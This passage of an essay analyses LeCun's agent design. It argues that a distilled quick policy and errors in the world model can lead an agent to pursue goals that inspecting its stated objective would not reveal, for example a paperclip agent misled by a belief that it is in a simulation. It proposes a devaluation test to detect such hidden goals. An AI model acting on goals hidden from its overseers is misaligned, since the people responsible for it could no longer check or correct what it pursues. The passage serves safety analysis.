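LeCun also proposes training a quick policy to copy the planner's decisions. Like the taxi that has only rules for turning, this policy would contain its own version of the goal.

Errors in the world model can have a similar effect. An agent that wants paperclips would normally make them. But if its model wrongly predicted that it was in a simulation whose operators would make a million paperclips in exchange for some other action, it would take that action instead. Its goal would still be the one its designers wrote, so inspecting the goal wouldn't reveal the problem.

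A proof that a policy meets its specification limits the damage a bad goal can do, but it doesn't replace the goal. If the specification allows 500 of 1,000 actions, the policy can still choose among those 500 according to a goal nobody has inspected. How much this matters depends on whether the specification rules out everything people would seriously object to.

Designers could give LeCun's agent the devaluation test that psychologists use on rats. They would change the intrinsic cost, allow no further training and see whether the agent's behaviour changes to match. The quick policy would fail because it chooses actions without computing the intrinsic cost. Designers could make the agent plan afresh for every important decision, but it would then lose the speed that the quick policy was meant to provide.
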